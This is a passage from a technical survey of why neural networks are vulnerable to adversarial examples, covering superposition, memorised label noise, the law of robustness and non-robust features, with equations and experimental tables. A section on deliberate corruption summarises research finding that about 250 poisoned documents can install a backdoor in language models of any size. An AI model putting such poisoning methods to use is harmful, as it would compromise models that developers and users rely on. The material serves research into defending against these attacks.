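They did look for signs of interference during attacks. In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 autoencoder features on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. This fits an attack that disturbs many features at once. However, images attacked with the single-step method FGSM activated only 128, although FGSM fools ordinary networks too. Adversarial examples therefore do not always activate many more features than clean images.

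### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the overlaps between features determine which perturbation works. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one of several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The researchers can therefore recompute the right answer after an attack and discard any perturbation that changed it, which they could not do with photographs.

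The network compresses the input to $h=W_e x$ and gives class $c$ the score $w_c^\top h$. To make it choose class $t$ instead of class $s$, the attacker needs to raise the difference between their scores. A perturbation $\delta$ changes that difference by

$$(w_t-w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta .$$

For a fixed Euclidean length, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the vector that multiplies it, so the optimal attack is

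$$\delta^*\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

In the trained networks, the entry of $\delta^*$ for an input that is evidence for class $c$ is roughly proportional to $w_c^\top(w_t-w_s)$. If the class directions are at right angles, this is zero for every class except $s$ and $t$, so the best attack changes only the evidence for those two. If the directions overlap, it also changes the evidence for other classes.

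PGD found nearly the same perturbations as predicted. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when directions coincide, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions, it was about zero. Such close agreement would be likely in any linear network, with or without superposition, because $\delta^*$ in such a network is the gradient of the score difference, and PGD follows gradients.

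Removing the superposition is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. In another version, they kept one class at right angles to the rest during training, and attacks between the other classes then did not affect its inputs.

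In this task, compression creates the weakness. But the task is unusually easy for the uncompressed network, which has enough dimensions to add up the evidence correctly for every class. It is always right, so by definition it has no adversarial examples. An image classifier can't be expected to become perfect with more dimensions.

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps to predict the push towards or away from each class, and compared this with the push the perturbation actually gave. They left out the original and target classes, since any successful attack has to move those. The results below are for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

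| Dimensions before the output | Accuracy on clean images | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between predicted and actual push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

In one example, a perturbation that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The correlation also fell on three other image collections, though less steeply on the two with many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34.

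The correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Some attacks still succeeded on the network with ten dimensions, where the class directions barely overlapped and predicted little about the attack. Those attacks must rely mainly on something else, perhaps superposition in earlier layers, which this comparison does not examine, or a different weakness.

Superposition can also increase without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a penalty developers routinely use to keep weights small during training, may push features closer together. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened it, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

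Stevinson and colleagues use shared overlaps to explain why attacks transfer between models, and they conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The logistic regression that confused 3s with 7s is evidence that it isn't necessary. That model was easy to attack, yet it has no superposition in their sense, because it reduces each image to a single number, from which several separate features can't be recovered. For large networks, the evidence so far supports a weaker claim, that superposition shapes some attacks and probably contributes to the vulnerability.

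### Are neurons cleaner than superposition implies?

The other half of the common-cause argument is that superposition makes networks hard to read, a claim that was challenged in late 2026. Researchers had long known that many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, and superposition became the leading explanation. On this account, a network with fewer neurons than features has to use each neuron for several features.

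In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata roughly estimated that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also changed the architecture of InceptionV1, an image classifier whose last layer had seemed almost impossible to interpret, and retrained it at the same size on the same training data. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not start mixing unrelated things. The toy models would lead one to expect such mixing, because in them a shortage of dimensions forces separate features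 to share space.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on what counts as one job. Other work points the same way, however. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons they studied in a larger model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some do have several unrelated ones. (Lewis, who had argued with Gorton that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, is one of the co-authors.)

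*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

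The evidence on size is more mixed. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a simple function, a person tracing one prediction in the largest model would have to examine a great many neurons.

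None of this settles whether networks use superposition, because whether a neuron has a single purpose is a separate question from whether its layer uses superposition. A neuron is one axis of a layer's space, whereas superposition depends on how many features the space holds and the angles between them. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, one along $(1,1)$ and the other along $(1,-1)$. These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition, but both neurons respond to both features.

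A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can have superposition even if each of its neurons represents only one feature. Its neurons sit in blocks called MLPs, which all read from and write to a shared vector called the residual stream. Each neuron writes along one fixed direction in that vector. If the blocks together contain more neurons representing different features than the vector has dimensions, some of those directions must overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects typical well-trained models to have superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the residual stream has a much greater need for compression and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much noise.

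Clean neurons therefore do not protect a network from the attack in the worked example, which depends only on the overlaps, not on their cause. Cammarata objects mainly to the idea that networks pack unrelated things together arbitrarily. But the overlaps that Stevinson and colleagues measured in their narrow networks are not arbitrary, since "cat" lies closer to "dog" than to most other classes, and attacks still exploited them. Weak activations hardly matter on ordinary text, but this offers little protection because an attacker can coordinate many weak changes so that they add up. There is no reason to expect that coordination in ordinary text.

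A more basic objection is that features may not be directions at all. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on its strength, and found pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but produce a third, unrelated one when added together. The interference formula cannot describe this behaviour, because in the formula a stronger push along a direction only adds more of the same feature. The formula may still be a good approximation for the small changes that adversarial attacks make.

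The retrained InceptionV1 would allow a fairly direct test of the common-cause argument. It has the same size and training data as the original network, but its last layer is far easier to interpret. If PGD fooled both networks equally often at the same perturbation limit, whatever made the original's neurons hard to interpret could not be the main reason it is easy to attack.

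## Wrong labels that the network memorises

Wrong labels, known as label noise, are the most obvious fault training data can have. Even standard research datasets contain them. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found mislabelled images in both MNIST and CIFAR-10 by checking the training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified.

Large networks usually fit the wrong labels in their training data along with the right ones. Fitting every training example exactly is called interpolation. In large networks it often does little harm to performance on new inputs, contrary to what classical statistics would suggest, and researchers call this benign overfitting. Heavy label noise still lowers test accuracy. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022), a CIFAR-10 network trained with 50% label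 noise scored 58.35% on test images, against 95.36% for one trained on clean labels. At lower noise rates, test accuracy can stay high while the network becomes much easier to attack.

### A pocket of error around each mistake

A network might classify every image correctly except those in a small pocket around one mislabelled training image. A new image almost never lands in the pocket, so test accuracy hardly changes. An attacker, however, can take an image near the pocket and move it inside.

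The pocket can be far smaller than the region it exposes. If the pocket extends 0.01 from the mislabelled image in every input value, and the attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, the attack works from anywhere within 0.11 of the image in every value. That region is 11 times as wide as the pocket in each direction, so with only ten input values its volume is $11^{10}$ (about 26 billion) times as large. The number of real images in that region depends on the data, but a pocket too small to show up in a test can endanger many inputs.

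Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, turned this idea into a theorem about every classifier that interpolates, whatever its architecture. Let $m$ be the number of training examples, $\eta$ the share of labels flipped at random, and $\varepsilon$ the perturbation budget. Choose any region $C$ of the input space, and let $\mu(C)$ be the probability that an input falls in it. Let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ needed to cover $C$, where a ball is the set of points within a given distance of its centre. If

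$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{q},$$

then, with probability at least $1-q$, an attacker can make the classifier err on at least a share $\mu(C)/4$ of all inputs.

The proof, for two classes, starts with whichever class accounts for at least half of the probability in $C$. Some of the balls may contain so little of the data that no mislabelled example ever lands in them. Paleka and Sanyal therefore drop every ball with less than $1/(2N)$ of that class's probability. Since there are only $N$ balls, the dropped ones together account for less than half. Each time the trainer draws an example of this class from $C$, it is a mislabelled one inside a given remaining ball with probability at least $\eta/(2N)$. The chance that the ball contains no mislabelled example after $m_0$ such draws is at most

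$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{2N}\Big)^{m_0}\le e^{-\eta m_0/2N}.$$

With as many examples as the theorem requires, this chance is so small that every remaining ball probably contains a mislabelled example. Any two points in a ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, so the attacker can move any input of this class in the ball onto the mislabelled example. The classifier gives the wrong answer there because it has fitted the wrong label. Multiplying half of the region by the half that the remaining balls cover gives the quarter in the theorem.

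For example, suppose that 100 balls cover all the data, 1% of labels are wrong, and we want 95% confidence. The number of examples required is

$$\frac{8\times100}{0.01}\times\ln\frac{200}{0.05}\approx 80{,}000\times 8.29\approx 660{,}000 .$$

About 6,600 of those labels are wrong, and they leave at least a quarter of all inputs open to attack. Under an earlier theorem by Sanyal and colleagues, about 76,000 examples are enough in the same case to make every input vulnerable. But the theorem assumes that each ball has an equal share of the data and contains only one class, and Paleka and Sanyal see no clear reason why real data sets would divide this way.

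### Why the bound is useless for MNIST

The number of balls needed to cover the space of possible images grows exponentially with the number of input values. In the max norm a ball is a cube, and for a perturbation budget of 0.2 each covering cube is 0.2 wide. Five cubes fit along each side of the space, so covering it for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, takes $5^{784}$ cubes, or about $10^{548}$. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that the training set would need even more examples, $10^{784}$. Yet label noise already makes networks trained on 50,000 MNIST images much easier to attack.

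Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, which would reduce the number of balls. Paleka and Sanyal used earlier results for CIFAR-10 to check whether this could explain the gap. Attacks succeeded about 80% of the time with 70% label noise and a budget of 0.001, and equally often with 10% noise and a budget of 0.004. If the data varied along $k$ dimensions, a budget four times as large should make up for a noise rate lower by a factor of $4^k$. The noise rate here is lower by a factor of 7, so $k$ would have to be about 1.4, which is far too low for colour photographs.

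The theorem is nearly the best possible for classifiers in general, so a better proof would not help. Paleka and Sanyal show this with points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. They define a classifier that fits about $1.01^d$ noisy examples and is wrong only at the mislabelled points themselves. In high dimensions these points are so spread out that an adversary can move hardly any inputs onto one, so the classifier is robust even though it fits the wrong labels.

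A classifier can therefore fit wrong labels without being as vulnerable as real networks are. Paleka and Sanyal infer that the extra vulnerability comes from the limits that the architecture sets and from implicit bias, a training algorithm's tendency to prefer some of the many solutions that fit the data. They illustrate this with data that lies along a horizontal line in a plane. One family of classifiers can fit a mislabelled point only with a T-shaped region, whose stem touches the line at that point and whose wide head lies just above the line. Ordinary inputs stay on the line and miss the head, so test accuracy remains high. But an attacker can change the predicted label of any input beneath the head by pushing it slightly upwards.

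They offer the T shape as an illustration, not as a description of what networks learn. For networks with one hidden layer, they conjecture that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and neurons, but do not prove it.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the idea on a simple problem they could fully control. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST and made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one or the other. They then flipped some of the labels, trained a small network until it fit every label, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 64/255.

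The result depended on the amount of pixel noise. With little noise, the copies of each image were so alike that the network could not distinguish the mislabelled ones from the rest, so it failed to fit them and stayed accurate and robust. With more noise, the network could use the random details of each copy to memorise its label. At the highest noise level, test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while error under attack rose sharply.

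The researchers also plotted the network's internal activations at different stages of training. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class, as expected if the attack moves inputs into pockets of error. After 20 training iterations, the network had learned the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones, and there were far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 iterations, when it had fitted every label. This timing is good evidence that memorising the wrong labels caused the vulnerability in this problem, and it suggests stopping training early as a remedy.

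Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to varying shares of the training images in the full MNIST collection. As that share grew, error under attack again rose steeply, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

In another run, Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the MNIST training labels. An ordinary network fitted all the training labels. A network trained adversarially with perturbations of up to 0.3 misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomised labels. They conclude that adversarial training avoids memorising some label noise. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 received random labels. Roughly a tenth of those would be right by chance, leaving about 8,100 wrong ones. The adversarially trained network therefore still fitted about seven in every eight wrong labels.

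Other adversarial training methods may memorise even more wrong labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Adversarial training with PGD failed to learn these labels at all, but a related method, TRADES, reached nearly 100% training accuracy, even on attacked images. TRADES includes a separate loss for unaltered images, and networks trained with it memorised the unaltered images before the attacked versions. When Dong and colleagues added a similar loss to the early stages of PGD training, it could learn the random labels too. So networks have enough capacity to memorise noise robustly, and whether they do depends on details of the training method.

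Dong and colleagues also argue that adversarial training can itself create label noise. An image of a cat may lie close to the boundary with another class, and an attacked version may lie closer still. Training the network to label the attacked version as a cat with complete certainty is then a mistake. They blame such labels for robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps improving on the training images while it falls on new ones. Penalising overconfident answers removed much of this overfitting.

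### Rare examples look like mistakes

During training, a correctly labelled picture of an unusual dog is hard to distinguish from a cat labelled as a dog, because few other examples support either label. A standard measure of memorisation, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, credit to Vitaly Feldman, treats both cases alike. For a training example $(x_i,y_i)$, it is

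$$\Pr\big[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{when trained with example } i\big]-\Pr\big[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{when trained without it}\big].$$

A picture of a typical dog scores near zero, because the network would have learned to recognise it from the other dogs anyway. Pictures of an unusual dog or a mislabelled cat score high.

Sanyal and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified had higher scores than average. Many were correctly labelled but unusual, and some had near-duplicates among the test images. An ordinary network that had memorised the training image also got the test image right, whereas the adversarially trained network got both wrong. This may explain some of the drop in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. As the researchers raised the Euclidean budget from 0 to 0.25 and then to 1.0, one image classifier's clean test accuracy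 fell from 95.25% to 92.77% and then to 81.62%. Its accuracy on the training images also fell, from 99.98% to 86.03%.

Correcting the labels would remove one source of vulnerability but would not make networks robust. Sanyal and colleagues state that classifiers are much more vulnerable in practice than memorised noise alone can explain. Even when they trained networks on artificial data with no wrong labels, the decision boundaries were too simple to stay far enough from the data. Under the four senses of "cause", label noise contributes to adversarial vulnerability but is not necessary for it.

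### The law of robustness

Pockets of error also force a function to change quickly. If a network gives one answer at a mislabelled point and the opposite answer close by, its output has to change steeply in between. The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, the smallest $L$ for which

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le L\,\|\delta\|$$

for every $x$ and $\delta$. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees that a small perturbation has only a small effect.

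A model generally needs about $n$ parameters to fit $n$ training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a model with $p$ parameters, their law of robustness is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2\le\sigma^2-\tau\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

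Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, the part of the variation in the labels that no model can predict from the inputs. The quantity $\tau$ is how far the training error has fallen below that level, which can happen only if the model has fitted some of the noise. The symbol $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to constants and logarithmic factors".

The theorem assumes that the noise level is above zero, the model's output depends smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters are not enormous. It also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant across typical inputs when $d$ is large. Gaussian data, points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and mixtures of such distributions all have this property.

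To see where the formula comes from, take labels that are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and fix a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data. By isoperimetry, the function cannot be near $+1$ on many inputs and near $-1$ on many others. The chance that it happens to fit all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

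$$e^{\,p-nd/L^2}.$$

This is negligible unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, which is the same as requiring $L$ to be at least $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. If we ignore the constants, a model with 60,000 parameters that fits noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least $\sqrt{784}=28$. Reducing it to about 1 would take 47 million parameters. Real images vary along far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke also repeated the estimate with an effective dimension of 15 to 150 and got 1 to 10 million parameters. In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack rose from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. By the same reasoning, a robust ImageNet model might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were training for robustness on ImageNet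 at the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons "highly speculative".

Under the law, a network must be large to fit noise smoothly, but a large network isn't necessarily smooth. The law doesn't apply if the labels are clean, since a small model might then fit the data smoothly and perfectly, or if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that a version of the law holds without noise, but expect that proving it would require studying how training algorithms behave.

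The Lipschitz constant is also an imperfect guide to accuracy under attack, because it describes the steepest place anywhere in the input space, and real inputs may not come near it. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits noisy labels exactly, its squared error on the training examples under attack is at most $(L\varepsilon)^2$, but its error on new examples cannot fall below $\sigma^2$. A smooth model can therefore seem robust on its training data and do much worse on new data.

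*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about the inputs, and its results suggest that very large data sets can make smooth interpolation harder. More and colleagues report that the Lipschitz constant must then grow at least in proportion to $n^{1/d}$. For 60,000 examples and 784 dimensions, this factor is only 1.01, and if the data has ten effective dimensions, it is only 3. Like the covering theorem, this bound matters mainly when the number of examples is huge relative to the dimension.

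### Which mistakes do damage

The theorems and most of the experiments above use uniform noise, in which every example is equally likely to be mislabelled. Human mistakes are less evenly spread. Paleka and Sanyal compared uniform noise with human mistakes, using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that annotators had relabelled, with three people voting on each image. About 9% of the resulting labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. Networks that fitted the human mistakes were harder to attack than networks that fitted the same amount of uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

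Experiments with random labels overstate the harm that ordinary labelling mistakes do, probably because people tend to mislabel unusual images. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores than average, so few other images resembled them, and memorising a wrong label for such an image exposes few inputs. Uniform noise also puts wrong labels in the middle of dense groups of ordinary images, where each one exposes more inputs.

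In their survey, Wei and colleagues link memorisation mainly to leaks of private data and describe adversarial attacks as "not obviously related" to it. This view is hard to reconcile with the effect of flipping labels in a controlled experiment, but it fits the result for human labelling mistakes in CIFAR-10 fairly well.

Interpolation can also do harm when every label is right. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), Donhauser and colleagues studied linear models with more parameters than examples. Many parameter settings fit the data exactly in such models, and a common choice is the one with the smallest Euclidean length. They showed that this solution does worse under attack than one trained with a penalty on large parameters, which prevents an exact fit. Their proof depends on the linear setting, so it does not show how large the effect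 is in deep networks.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, cover every method that interpolates, in problems where the model predicts a number from noisy measurements. They compare the best such method with the best method of any kind. Without an attacker, interpolation costs almost nothing. If an attacker can move each input by up to $r$, it adds an error of order

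$$n r^d$$

while this quantity is small. This is roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach, and it grows with $n$. Once about one noisy example is within reach of a typical input, the worst-case error of an interpolating method stops shrinking as data accumulates, and with still more data it grows.

Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size, and it also appeared in their simulations. In one, with a single input and a reach of 0.1, they raised the number of training examples from 80 to 300. Under attack, the error of an interpolating method rose from 1.233 to 2.246, while that of a similar non-interpolating method fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

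They also trained a neural network to predict cars' fuel economy from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, its ordinary error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. Error under attack was lowest after about 20 passes, slightly before ordinary error reached its minimum. Overfitting did less damage with seven predictors instead of two, as expected from the $r^d$ in the formula. For images with thousands of pixels, $nr^d$ is practically zero for small perturbations, so the theorem supports the general mechanism but cannot explain why image classifiers are vulnerable.

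### Deliberate corruption

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can flip labels deliberately, which is one form of poisoning. Sanyal and colleagues warn that this could make a model easier to attack without lowering its test accuracy.

Choosing which labels to flip gives a poisoner little advantage over flipping them at random. Paleka and Sanyal compared a poisoner, who places a fixed number of mislabelled points wherever they do most damage, with random flipping at the same rate. Random flipping makes at least half as many inputs vulnerable as the best poisoning does, provided that its training set is larger by roughly a logarithmic factor and the person attacking the finished model has twice the perturbation budget. This comparison assumes that the poisoner wants to make as many inputs vulnerable as possible. Someone who plants a backdoor cares about only one trigger and may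 need far fewer examples.

Earlier studies of poisoning during a large language model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that the attacker controlled some percentage of the data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every size. The largest data set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poisoned data needed fell by a similar factor. They found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the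 later training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model little reason to unlearn the response. The covering theorem has a similar feature, although it concerns a different kind of failure. Multiplying both sides of its condition by $\eta$ gives the number of wrong labels needed:

$$m\eta\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(C)}\,\ln\frac{2N}{q}.$$

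The right-hand side does not depend on the size of the data set. In the worked example, 6,600 wrong labels do the same damage whether they make up 1% of 660,000 examples or 0.1% of 6.6 million. A developer who checks only that the share of bad data is low could therefore miss both harmful wrong labels and a backdoor, which may involve only a few hundred documents among many millions.

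## Fragile and biased cues in the training data

Training data can make a network vulnerable even when every label is correct. A correctly labelled photograph of a dog shows ears and a tail, but it may also contain faint pixel patterns that are slightly more common in photographs of dogs than in others. People do not notice these patterns, but a network can learn from them, and a small perturbation may be enough to reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples arise from such cues, which networks learn because they help predict the correct label.

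### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $\phi$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\phi(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0 .$$

It is a robust feature if some correlation remains after the attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation for each input:

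$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0 .$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test. For example, if a feature has a correlation of 0.2 with the label and an attacker can always push its value 0.5 in the wrong direction, the correlation becomes $-0.3$ and the feature points to the wrong class.

Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Adversarial training discourages the non-robust ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests a link with superposition, since the features that adversarially trained networks drop tend to be those that interfere most with others.

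### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one strong cue, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

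Each weak cue is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$, where $y$ is the correct label and $\eta$ is small. If $p=0.95$, the strong cue is right 95% of the time. If $\eta=0.03$, each weak cue has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But the average of $d=10{,}000$ weak cues has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize accuracy will therefore rely on the weak cues.

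An attacker with a max-norm budget of $2\eta=0.06$ can move the mean of the weak cues from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The classifier that averages them is then right only 0.13% of the time. The same attacker can barely change the strong cue, which is always $+1$ or $-1$.

No other way of combining the cues avoids the conflict. Consider inputs whose strong cue points to $+1$ and whose weak cues look like those of class $-1$. In ordinary data, they come from class $-1$ when its strong cue happens to be wrong, which is a share $1-p$ of that class. Under attack, the same inputs come from class $+1$, where they make up a share $p$. The classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, so every answer that is right under attack is wrong on ordinary data. The attacked case is $p/(1-p)$ times as common. Where both kinds of cue agree, the corresponding ratio is smaller, so overall

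$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{error rate on clean inputs}.$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong cue has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

Even a linear classifier with unlimited data and correct labels has this weakness, so fragile cues are enough to cause vulnerability in this problem. The attack adds up many small effects, as in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, but the example also shows why a classifier would spread its weight over thousands of inputs, because each one carries a little real information.

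The conflict depends on $p$ being less than 1, meaning that no single robust cue is perfectly reliable. This may not hold for photographs, since people recognise objects in them accurately and small perturbations do not fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle cues that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from the brittle cues.

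### Two rebuilt data sets

To find out whether real images contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set in two ways. One version was meant to keep only robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded $g(x)$, its activations just before the output layer, for each training image $x$. Then they started from an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels to solve

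$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

The new image $x_r$ received the label of $x$. Because the starting image was unrelated to that label, any feature that the robust network ignored should no longer predict it. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. They then used ordinary training to fit new networks to each set of images and tested them on the original test images.

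| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Euclidean budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

With only the images changed, ordinary training produced a much more robust network, though it was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. The control rules out the rebuilding procedure as the cause.

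The other data set was built to test whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class for each training image, used PGD to perturb the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, such as dogs labelled as cats. Yet networks trained on them did well on normal test images with correct labels. When the target classes were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

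*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) offers a less surprising explanation for some of this success: at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy could come from faint robust features that the attack had added. A second version of the experiment, which is less open to this objection, labeled every image in a class as the next class in the list. A network that learned from the visible contents would call dogs by the next class's name, and so would get normal test images wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the simplified ImageNet, so the perturbations must have carried information that also holds for normal images.

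In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both CIFAR-10 versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that such features are also common in medical images.

This result means that an attacker who can imperceptibly alter every training image can poison a network without changing the labels, as Nakkiran (2019) points out in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Checking the labels would therefore not reveal the attack. By the figures above, the attacker could make a CIFAR-10 network assign 43.7% of test images to a chosen wrong class, for example by classifying cats as birds.

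### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran's main argument is that many adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, so it tends to add whatever the network associates with that class. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ on the same task and searched for a perturbation that fooled the original network $f$ but none of the others:

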